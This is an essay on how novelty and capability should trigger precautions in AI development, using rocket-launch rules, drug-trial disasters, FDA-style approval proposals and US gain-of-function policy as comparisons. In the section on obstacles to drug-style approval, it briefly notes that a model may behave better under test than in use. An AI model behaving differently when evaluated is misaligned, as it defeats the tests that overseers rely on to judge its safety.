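# Novelty-based and capability-based triggers for precaution in AI development

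## What a precaution trigger is and why novelty or capability might set it off

A precaution trigger is the condition that, once met, brings a stated precaution into force. Safety rules in many fields include one. A novelty trigger is met when a method, product or use differs enough from those with a safety record. For example, when a new drug is first tested in humans, the people running the trial start with a low dose and watch the volunteer closely, even if the drug looked mild in animals. A capability trigger is met when testers measure a dangerous ability in a system or cannot show that the ability is absent. An AI company with a typical safety policy, for example, adds its strongest protections to a model only once tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

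The difference matters for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each new one tends to be both different from its predecessors in some respect and more capable, so whoever writes a safety rule has to decide which of these should trigger precautions.

### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger has five parts: an observation, a threshold to compare it with, a default for when the measurement is missing or unclear, an action that follows, and a point at which the precaution ends. The observation and the threshold are the visible parts, but the same observation can lead to quite different policies depending on the other three.

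Rocket launches provide an example. An American launch operator must estimate the chance that its vehicle will fail in order to calculate the danger to the public. *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, treats vehicles with fewer than two flights separately. The observation is the number of flights, and the threshold is two. A vehicle below the threshold has almost no record of its own, so the operator turns to "similar" vehicles, meaning those that other teams developed and launched under similar circumstances. These serve as the comparator, the earlier product against which someone judges a new one. The action is to base the estimate on the comparator's failures. This special treatment ends automatically once the vehicle has flown twice.

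The default for unclear measurements has already decided what happened in a real case. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky calls the gap between those two findings a "grey zone". If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger, it would not have switched on the safeguards in that time.

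The action a trigger requires determines how much error is acceptable in the rest of the trigger. Extra monitoring is a small burden, so a false alarm (a harmless case in which the trigger fires) does little damage and the threshold can be low. Halting development is far more disruptive, which pushes the people who set the threshold to raise it and accept more misses (dangerous cases in which the trigger does not fire).

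Novelty wears off with experience, so a novelty trigger can specify when its precautions end, as the rocket rule does. Because an ability does not wear off in this way, precautions against a model that can advise on weapons have to stay until something else makes them unnecessary, and few rules specify what that would be.

### The case for novelty

The argument for novelty triggers starts from the limits of a safety record. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considers the probability that an airbag will fail to release in a collision. Accident statistics give this probability for cars already on the road. They can be used for a new model only if the construction is essentially unchanged, and Hansson advises against relying on them after significant changes.

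Even for cars of the same kind, the failure rate can be substantial despite a clean record. Suppose independent trials each have the same unknown probability of failure, p. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5 percent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After thirty trials without a failure, the bound is about 10 percent (9.5 by the exact formula). Lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

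In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the formula to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists also use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that did not appear in any trial.

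By the same arithmetic, a precaution can last too long. In October 2000 the FAA proposed to treat every launch vehicle as having a 31 percent chance of failure on each of its first 15 flights and a 10 percent chance on each of the next 15. The FAA would still have assigned the 31 percent figure to the fifteenth flight of a rocket with 14 successes and no failures, although the exact bound from the rocket's own record would by then have been about 19 percent. The FAA's *Guide ELV Probability Failure Analysis* later described the proposal as rigid and offered a replacement.

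When failures are rare, showing that a system is reliable can take an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. To show with 95 percent confidence that the cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure, which is almost exactly what 3/n gives. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not supply this evidence before the cars went on sale.

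All of this assumes that p stays constant. The bound applies to the kind of trial that produced it, and the algebra gives no basis for extending it to a different kind. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher in London, accepts the calculation for self-driving cars but adds that its assumption of an unchanging system in unchanging use is normally wrong. Jones (2025) reproduces his message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* and disputes it on other points. Strigini still thinks the calculation is useful, because a claim that fails under the most favourable assumption will fail under any other.

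*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of an old record still counts after a very small change, in which the same car drives in the same city, first in autumn and winter, then in spring and summer. The hypothetical assessor is 90 percent confident that the second season is no more dangerous than the first, and starts out 80 percent confident that the failure rate in each is at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios. On those assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, up to a ceiling that depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. The discount is severe because the method takes the worst case among all the beliefs that fit the assumptions, but it applies even though the assessor expected the change to be for the better. A trigger that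 sorts products into "new" and "not new" either discards the whole record or carries all of it over, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object to both.

A thin record is only ignorance, though, and ignorance by itself does not justify a costly precaution. Almost any decision might end in disaster by some route that nobody foresees, as Hansson observes, so people need some way to tell when an unknown danger deserves attention. He offers four informal criteria:

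- Asymmetry. The uncertainty must lie more on one side of the choice than the other. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to nuclear war, but so might the decision not to build it. Releasing a genetically altered earthworm that will displace the common one is far more uncertain than leaving the soil alone. Hansson treats this criterion as necessary but not sufficient.
- Novelty. Unknown dangers come mainly from new and untested phenomena. A new substance in the stratosphere qualifies; a new bridge does not.
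- Absence of limits in space and time. If the effects will stay local or fade, the unknown part of them is less urgent.
- Interference with complex systems in balance, such as ecosystems, which people may be unable to restore after a major disturbance.

On this account, novelty has to be considered together with the other factors. It indicates where we lack experience, but how much that should worry us depends on how far the possible effects reach and how reversible they are.

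The standard objection to a novelty trigger is that everything is new in some respect. Every car differs from the last one off the line, and every AI model has different weights (the numbers that training sets and that make up the model). If any difference counts, the trigger always fires. Hansson (2005) addresses a version of this problem in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, which looks at debates about nanotechnology where both enthusiasts and critics argue from what the technology could conceivably do. There is no limit to such arguments, so he proposes two tests to rule some out. The first is to look for an opposite effect that is just as plausible and at least as important. For example, tiny flying robots might be used for attack, but they might also gather intelligence that prevents wars. The second is to ask whether the feared outcome is equally plausible without the technology.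 Hansson argues that the worry that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor fails this test, because it applies to almost any useful invention.

The tests rule out vague worries, but they don't determine which differences make a product new. Deciding that requires something to compare the product with and a stated list of the differences that matter, and some of these choices can be based on evidence. For example, before physicists built more powerful particle accelerators, some feared that the higher energies might create a form of matter that would consume the earth. Others answered that particles from space constantly strike the earth with the same or higher energies, so the collisions were not new even though the machine was.

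A novelty trigger can also prevent the research that would settle whether there is a danger. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning against producing "polywater", a supposed form of water that might convert all the natural water on the planet into polywater. Attempts to repeat the experiments soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson notes that if scientists had heeded the warning, they might still not know this.

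### The case for capability

An AI system cannot do harm that it lacks the ability to do. A model with a completely new design but no useful knowledge of chemistry will not help anyone make nerve gas, whereas a conventional model with expert knowledge might. If testers can measure dangerous abilities directly, the novelty of a design seems a poor substitute. Strong safeguards also take money and time and block legitimate uses, so it seems wasteful to impose them on models that lack those abilities.

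Karnofsky turned these two ideas into a framework in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a certain capability, called the tripwire, certain protections must be in place, and that the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready. He gives the example of a would-be attacker who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

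The attraction is partly political, because people who expect dangerous models within a year can sign the same commitment as people who think such models will never arrive. The second group expects the commitment to require little of them beyond testing.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, reserves tripwires for threats with very high damage potential, meaning a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage to society or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The protections must also be hard to put in place. If a quick and cheap measure would be enough, developers can adopt it as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible, without a trigger. The argument for waiting therefore applies only to expensive measures.

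It also depends on measurement, and nobody can measure the weapons tripwire directly. The ideal experiment would give a group of novices the model and basic equipment, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes substitutes, from most to least realistic. Novices could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. A human expert could play the part of the model over a chat channel, so that researchers could learn which steps need help and build quicker tests from the transcripts. The cheapest option is to give the model exam questions on chemistry and biology. Most testing in 2024 was of this kind. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show that a model is close.

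Karnofsky offers two ways to handle that ambiguity. The first is a buffer, so that protections take effect when tests show that a model is near the tripwire, before anyone has shown that it has crossed. The second is a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that does well might still lack the real-world ability, but there would be no practical way left to check, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it and act accordingly. Both approaches shift the burden of proof towards showing that the model lacks the ability. With a generous buffer, a capability trigger fires when there isn't enough evidence that the model is safely below the tripwire, which makes it more like a novelty trigger than its defenders usually admit.

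A buffer can't protect against a danger nobody thought to test for, because a tripwire needs a named threat and a test for it. The Carnegie Endowment paper concedes that risks no one has yet imagined may turn out to matter more than those on the list. It replies that many different threats call for the same protections, such as strong security for model weights. That argument has some force, but developers would add those protections only if one of the named tripwires was triggered first. Hansson's criteria do cover unnamed dangers, though they also produce the false alarms already described. Karnofsky himself has since written that binding commitments about the future are harder to get right than he had thought.

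### Method or result, before or after

Precaution triggers can differ in timing as well as in whether they concern novelty or capability. A trigger can depend on a method, meaning how people make or use something, or on a result, meaning what the thing can do. People can apply either kind before the thing exists or afterwards.

| | Before the thing exists | After it exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Limits on the computing power planned for training an AI model | The first human dose of a new drug |
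| **Result** | Gain-of-function rules; forecasts that an AI model will reach a capability threshold | Tests of a trained AI model against a capability threshold |

The drug belongs on the right because chemists have already made it and only its use in a human body is new. The case is somewhat mixed, though, because results from animals help to set the starting dose. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, sits in the top row because it measures what developers put in. Lawmakers use it as a proxy trigger, an easily counted stand-in for the capability they care about.

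Gain-of-function research alters an organism, often a virus, so that it gains or strengthens some ability. The rules that govern this research usually depend mainly on whether scientists can reasonably expect the work to yield a more transmissible or more deadly pathogen, regardless of how new the technique is. People often call these rules novelty-based, presumably because the experiments produce something that did not exist before, but they use an anticipated-outcome trigger. Like the capability thresholds for AI, this trigger concerns a dangerous property, but unlike most of them, it relies on a forecast.

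A test gives stronger evidence than a forecast, but it comes too late if a virus or model is dangerous as soon as it exists. An enhanced virus can escape from the laboratory that made it, and thieves can copy a model's weights before its release. Under Karnofsky's example commitment, a developer without adequate security should therefore not even store a model that has crossed the tripwire. The Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledges that, in practice, the developer would probably have to pause at the first warning signs, based on a prediction about a model it has not yet trained.

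## First-in-human drug trials

The first human dose of a new drug is probably the best-established novelty trigger. The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical trials in human medicines* explains that national regulators authorise clinical trials in the European Union. A company needs this authorisation even if its compound appeared harmless in animal tests.

A drug's novelty triggers the precautions, but test results then help determine the size of the first dose, how fast later doses rise and when the trial stops.

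### From animals to the first volunteer

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) covers new chemical and biological drugs. Researchers first test a drug in animals to find the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which they see no harm. They convert this dose into an equivalent human dose, usually in proportion to body surface area, and divide the result by a safety factor, normally ten or more. Under the guideline, the safety factor depends partly on how novel the active substance is and how well the test animals represent humans.

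A second method bases the starting dose on the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose that researchers expect to have any effect in a human. They estimate it from experiments on human cells and from how tightly the drug binds to its target. Jennifer Sims, a drug-company scientist, compares the two methods in her slides *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. She asks why anyone would start with the highest dose they think is safe when they could start with the lowest dose they think is active. Similarly, the European guideline now recommends that healthy volunteers normally start below the dose at which researchers expect the drug to work.

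One volunteer receives the drug before the rest of the group, a practice called sentinel dosing. If the trial includes a placebo, a second volunteer can receive it at the same time. Staff watch for reactions and review the results before they treat anyone else. They watch for longer if the drug is slow to act or poorly understood. The next group gets a higher dose only after a review of the previous group. The trial plan must state a maximum exposure and the largest permitted dose increase from one group to the next. Increases should be smaller where the drug's effect rises steeply with dose.

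The plan must also include stopping rules. In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing stops if one person has a "serious" reaction that the drug may have caused. A serious reaction is one that threatens life, requires a hospital stay or causes disability. Dosing also stops if two people in the same group have "severe" reactions, which disrupt daily life but don't meet the definition of serious.

### TGN1412

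A trial in London in March 2006 went wrong at the first dose. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody developed by TeGenero. It bound to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which help direct the immune system, and activated those cells without the second signal they normally need. TeGenero hoped this would multiply the T cells that restrain immune attacks, and so treat diseases like rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys had received 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks without apparent harm, and British and German regulators had approved the trial (Attarwala 2010, *TGN1412*).

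Sims sets out how TeGenero got from the monkey dose to the human one, and what the other method would have given:

| Step | Dose (mg per kg) |
|---|---|
| NOAEL in monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent of that dose | 16 |
| After a tenfold safety factor | 1.6 |
| Dose given, after a 160-fold safety factor | 0.1 |
| MABEL from the growth of human T cells in the laboratory | about 0.003 |
| MABEL from the share of receptors occupied | about 0.001 |

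TeGenero was cautious by the standards of the first method. It used a safety factor 16 times the usual minimum, and the volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

The receptor calculation gives a very different result. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly C / (C + K), where C is the concentration of the drug and K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied. A 70-kilogram man given 0.1 mg per kg receives 7 mg, which gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar in 2.5 litres of blood plasma. K for TGN1412 was 1.88 nanomolar, so the drug would occupy about 90 percent of the receptors at once. Sims considers that acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but she suggests less than 10 percent for one that switches this receptor on. A dose of 0.001 mg per kg gives about 9 percent. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor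 occupancy* later reported a laboratory measurement of 45 to 80 percent at the dose the men received, which is lower than the calculation but still far above the 10 percent Sims suggests.

The volunteers therefore got about 100 times the dose that this version of MABEL would have allowed. TeGenero would have needed a safety factor of 16,000 to get from the monkey result to 0.001 mg per kg, and there was no reason in the monkey data to use one that large.

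Eight men entered the trial and six received the drug. Senn, in *Ethical and Practical Issues in Phase 1 Trials in Healthy Volunteers*, explains that the six were dosed one after another, not simultaneously as some accounts say, but the intervals were too short to help. Attarwala reports that the first man was already showing symptoms when the sixth received his infusion. The activated T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals, and these caused severe inflammation. All six were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, and all survived, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. Because the reaction began within minutes, a pause of a few hours after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five.

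The monkey tests were misleading because the relevant cells in monkeys lacked the drug's target. In humans, the cytokines came mainly from CD4+ effector memory cells, a type of T cell. In the monkey species TeGenero used, those cells do not carry CD28, as *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains, and nobody knew this in 2006. TeGenero had sensibly checked that TGN1412 bound about equally well to monkey and human CD28, but this check could not reveal which cells had the receptor. There were some hints of trouble. Cytokine levels had risen moderately in the monkeys, and the company's briefing document for investigators mentioned a possible cytokine reaction.

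The novelty trigger worked here in that regulators reviewed the drug before anyone took it, but the precautions that followed were too weak because they relied on the wrong comparator. A government-appointed expert group found no evidence that the reaction was anything other than the drug acting on its intended target, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. The group warned of an "inherent hazard" in drugs that act specifically on human biology, since they will have weaker effects in other animals. It also recommended cautious starting doses for high-risk drugs and an observation period between one volunteer and the next, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

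The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on these trials in 2007 as a direct result. Until then, the first dose had usually been based on the animal NOAEL. According to EUPATI, a European programme that teaches patients about drug development, researchers now use MABEL for many biotechnology-derived medicines and where they have identified particular risks. But Sims points out that even after a safe first dose, later, larger doses must eventually reach the range where the drug acts. If the drug's effect rises sharply with dose, a single increase can take volunteers from no response to a full one.

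### BIA 10-2474

The next disaster, which came later in the sequence, involved BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial. It blocked fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH), an enzyme that breaks down the cannabis-like substances the body makes. Bial hoped to use it to treat pain and anxiety, among other conditions. Other companies had already tested several FAAH inhibitors in people, who had tolerated them well.

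The trial took place in Rennes, France. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg without any safety concerns, and that a study of how food affected the drug was also uneventful. The trial then moved on to repeated doses. In January 2016, six volunteers taking 50 mg a day developed severe neurological symptoms after several days, and one died. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018) suggests a possible threshold effect that the earlier data had not predicted. Each dose was half the largest single dose that previous volunteers had taken safely, but five daily doses came to 250 mg.

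The good record of other FAAH inhibitors showed that people could tolerate having the enzyme blocked, but not what else a new molecule might do. BIA 10-2474 appears to have harmed people by affecting other enzymes in the brain that process fats, although Karakunnel and colleagues note that the exact cause remains uncertain. TGN1412, by contrast, harmed people through its intended target. Experience with other drugs that share a target can help predict that kind of harm, but it is nearly useless for predicting harm through unintended targets.

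The shared target then led people to overestimate the risk of similar drugs. After the death, companies halted all other trials of FAAH inhibitors. Nearly 18 months later, American and European regulators concluded that the harm was specific to BIA 10-2474, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar effects, so the long halt looks like a false alarm, though it was reasonable while the cause was unknown.

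Reviewers disagree about how clearly the animal tests had shown the danger. *Beyond Body Weight* describes the drug as adequately tolerated in animals. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that some animals died in tests to find the highest tolerable dose, and that others became weak and uncoordinated even at doses below the toxic range. Research Professional News (2017) reported that official investigators found shortcomings in how the trial was run but concluded that it had complied with the existing rules.

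A trigger tied only to the first dose cannot catch harm of this kind. One remedy is to treat each change in exposure as new, as the 2017 revision of the European guideline largely does. By then many trials combined single doses, repeated doses and food studies in one plan, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials*. The revision extended the guideline to these trials. Staff should review the earlier results before starting each new part, and sentinel dosing is now expected for repeated-dose groups as well as single-dose groups. The plan must limit how long each group takes the drug. This version took effect in February 2018, and the European Medicines Agency's *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* still lists it as current.

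People who run such trials found the new rules fairly easy to adapt to. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports a European survey in which 74 percent of respondents described little more than minor changes to how they chose a starting dose. But more than 90 percent thought the rules as a whole marked a clear change in practice. Britain's regulator told the researchers that it had not rejected any trial for failing to follow the revision, and that it would accept a trial without sentinel dosing if the company gave a suitable justification.

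Even repeated safety checks can miss harm that takes longer to appear than the checks last. In the early 1990s, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B. Attarwala recounts that animals had tolerated doses a hundred times larger than the human one, and that 43 patients had taken the drug for two or four weeks with no sign of liver damage at first examination. By the rule of three, seeing no harm in 43 patients implies a risk below about 7 percent, but only for harm that appears within four weeks. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but this came too late for patients who had already taken enough to be harmed. Seven developed severe liver damage, of whom five died and two survived only with transplants. When scientists later gave fialuridine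 to infected woodchucks, the animals seemed well for eight weeks and began to get sick around the twelfth.

### How often volunteers come to harm

Disasters like these are very rare. The European Medicines Agency's *Improving safety of first-in-human clinical trials* (2016) counted about 14,700 phase 1 trials, the earliest stage of human testing, in the European Union since 2005. They involved 305,000 participants and included 3,100 first-in-human studies. The agency knew of only two severe incidents in that time, including Rennes, or one per 1,550 first-in-human studies.

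Less dramatic harm is also uncommon. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania analysed 394 trials that Pfizer ran at its own sites between 2004 and 2011. According to Penn Today, the university's news service, 34 of the 11,028 participants (0.31 percent) had a serious adverse event. Researchers attributed 11 of these events to the drug, about one for every 1,000 participants, and seven to trial procedures such as tests. Nobody died or suffered lasting disability because of a drug. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* reports 15 serious events among 3,194 participants in 65 trials at a unit in Leeds. First-in-human trials there had a lower risk of adverse events than the other phase 1 trials.

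The rate of one or two cases per thousand measures how often the precautions failed, because the trials took place with those precautions in place. Companies had already dropped compounds that did badly in animals, and volunteers started on doses chosen to do very little. The Leeds result fits the explanation that these precautions reduced the danger, since first-in-human trials should have been the worst if novelty alone determined it. Many of the drugs probably were harmless at any dose that a sensible company would have tried, and for those the trigger was a false alarm, but the share of false alarms remains unknown.

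Whatever the share of false alarms is, drug regulators can tolerate a high one because each false alarm adds fairly little work. A phase 1 trial typically involves 20 to 80 people in groups of three to six, and companies would need most of the information anyway to choose a dose for patients.

### Drug-style approval for AI

Several people have proposed a similar approval step for AI. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the emeritus professor Gary Marcus called for a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. *Safe before sale* (2023), which Stein and Dunlop wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also took the FDA as a model. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stresses that drug companies have a strong reason to produce good evidence because they cannot sell a drug until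 a regulator approves it, whereas a large technology company can treat fines as a routine cost. *Certified Safe* (2024) advocates approval for frontier models, but only after governments have put several supporting measures in place.

*An FDA for AI* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, makes the most detailed comparison. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. They conclude that frontier AI does not yet meet the conditions that make this work for drugs, though they think better tests and experience with lighter rules could change that.

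The analogy with drug trials works best for staged exposure. An AI developer can give a model to a few users, watch what happens and expand access only if nothing serious goes wrong. It can write the stopping rules in advance, when it has less reason to explain away a bad result. The Rennes trial suggests that letting a model work for days at a time, remember earlier sessions or control other software could each require a separate small trial, because a model that has answered short questions safely might still cause trouble under these new conditions.

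An escalation plan, however, needs a unit of dose that stays the same from one day to the next. A milligram of TGN1412 was the same substance in every syringe, and doctors could give half or a tenth as much. Developers can count a model's users or the hours it runs, but neither number reliably indicates danger, since one expert criminal may do more harm than a million ordinary customers. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training or changes to the software around a model can alter what it does, which makes it hard to say when a modified model is new enough to need fresh approval. These changes also make evidence harder to pool, because reports about many versions of a model may not form one large sample the way data from thousands of patients who took the same molecule do.

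Drugs and AI models also differ in the risk from copying. A drug that fails its trials is usually shelved, and few people would want to steal it. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product, and a developer that has released the weights openly cannot recall them. Stopping a drug trial ends the volunteers' exposure, but stopping work on a model would not remove the copies that other people already have.

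The London and Rennes trials injured only people who had agreed to take part. If an AI model helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, the victims will mostly be people who never used the model, so even a small trial can endanger far more people than it has users. By Hansson's criteria, a drug trial has firm limits in space that an AI trial may lack.

Drugs and AI models also differ in when approval is needed. A new molecule is almost harmless until someone takes it, so approval before the first human dose comes early enough. For an AI model, waiting until release may be too late, since theft or the model's own actions could cause harm during development. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators should have to approve some large training runs, or even the operation of large data centres. Anderljung and colleagues, as quoted by the AI Now Institute, likewise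 suggest requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and potentially one to develop it. A regulator deciding before training would have to rely on forecasts or on evidence from earlier models.

Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement as one of the two greatest obstacles. Regulators can usually find out that a company is testing a drug, because hospitals, insurers and professional bodies are involved. They have much less insight into AI developers, although the companies that supply computing power might notice very large training runs because they use so much of it. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement once a drug is on sale. For drugs it approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies after five years.

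The second obstacle is a shortage of well-understood harms to test for. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they know how to measure it and how it tends to progress. For AI, some of the worst outcomes have never happened, and testers tend to examine the scenarios they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use, a problem that does not arise with drugs. The contrast with drugs is easy to overstate, though, since cytokine release was a known danger and the standard animal test still missed it for TGN1412.

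Events in 2026 gave critics an example of how an approval system without clear criteria might work. In July the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described how the White House had set up a nominally voluntary evaluation process for frontier models and then used export controls against two of Anthropic's, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic shut the models down because it could not reliably exclude foreign nationals, and Fable returned weeks later with tighter restrictions. The Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI, but it considers this arrangement worse in some ways, since nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The trigger therefore lacked a known threshold and a known point at which the precaution would end, whereas a drug company knows before its trial starts which reactions will stop it.

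Drug regulators developed such rules slowly, often after people had been hurt. A 1906 American law let the government remove drugs from sale but not block them beforehand. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, after a crisis, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. The European guideline came after the London trial, and its revision came after the Rennes trial. Carpenter and Ezell favour a similar learning process for AI but acknowledge its main weakness, which is that the most severe accidents might be hard to recover from.

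## Gain-of-function research rules

American rules on gain-of-function research rely mostly on forecasts of what an experiment will produce, because a virus that scientists have made deadlier or more contagious can infect the people who made it and then spread to the public. Approval before first use, which comes early enough for a drug, could come too late for such a virus.

The usual definition of gain-of-function research covers any change that helps an infectious agent or toxin to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts. Scientists do this research to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Taken literally, the definition includes routine work, such as adapting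 a human virus to mice to test a drug on them. The American government has spent more than a decade trying to separate the dangerous experiments from the rest.

### From ferrets to a funding ban

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* recounts that researchers working on H5N1 voluntarily paused their work for about a year, until January 2013.

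The government's early rules relied on a list of pathogens. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* describes a 2014 policy under which federally funded scientists working with any of 15 pathogens had to alert their institutions to possible misuse. When officials checked a few hundred projects involving those pathogens, only a handful met the criteria for special attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*.

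In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House also paused funding for a narrower set of experiments. The pause covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It initially stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, later exempted ten of them.

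A review framework replaced the pause in December 2017. If a funding agency thought a project was likely to create or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", it had to send the project to a health department committee before funding it. To qualify, the pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, and the framework exempted surveillance and vaccine production. By 2022 the committee had reviewed only three projects. Dangerous experiments may have been rare, or the agencies may have referred too few of them, and the public had little information to tell which.

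The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. It combined a longer list of agents with nine experimental outcomes, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment. It also added a second level of review for work likely to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). COGR, an association of research universities, still expected it to "vastly" expand the number of agents and experiments that needed review.

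Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that required a replacement. Two days later, in its *Implementation Update*, NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June, according to a University of Maine notice to its researchers, NIH moved to end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and to suspend the others at least until the new policy was in place.

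### The policy of July 2026

The order allowed 120 days for the replacement, but it took more than 14 months. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, abandons the list of agents. It applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or certain materials, and it names seven outcomes:

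1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or better at evading detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a population of humans, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
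7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Besides producing an outcome on this list, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or heavy losses in farm trade. The spread of dangerous information can also count as such a consequence.

Federal agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and meets the second condition. Whether a scientist seeks an outcome depends on the experiment's purpose, which a reviewer can usually find in the proposal. Deciding whether the experiment has a substantial risk of achieving the outcome requires a forecast. The "achieves" part of the rule is closer to a capability trigger because it depends on a finding about something that now exists. The 2025 order covered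 only work that sought or achieved an outcome, so the forecast was a later addition.

The policy separates this prohibited research from "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies can fund after an outside review. Research falls in the second category if it could result in one of the outcomes, meaning that relevant experts would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood" rather than consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't define a substantial risk. A scientist who sees a 5 percent chance of a more transmissible virus therefore has no numerical threshold for telling whether the project is banned, needs review or is exempt.

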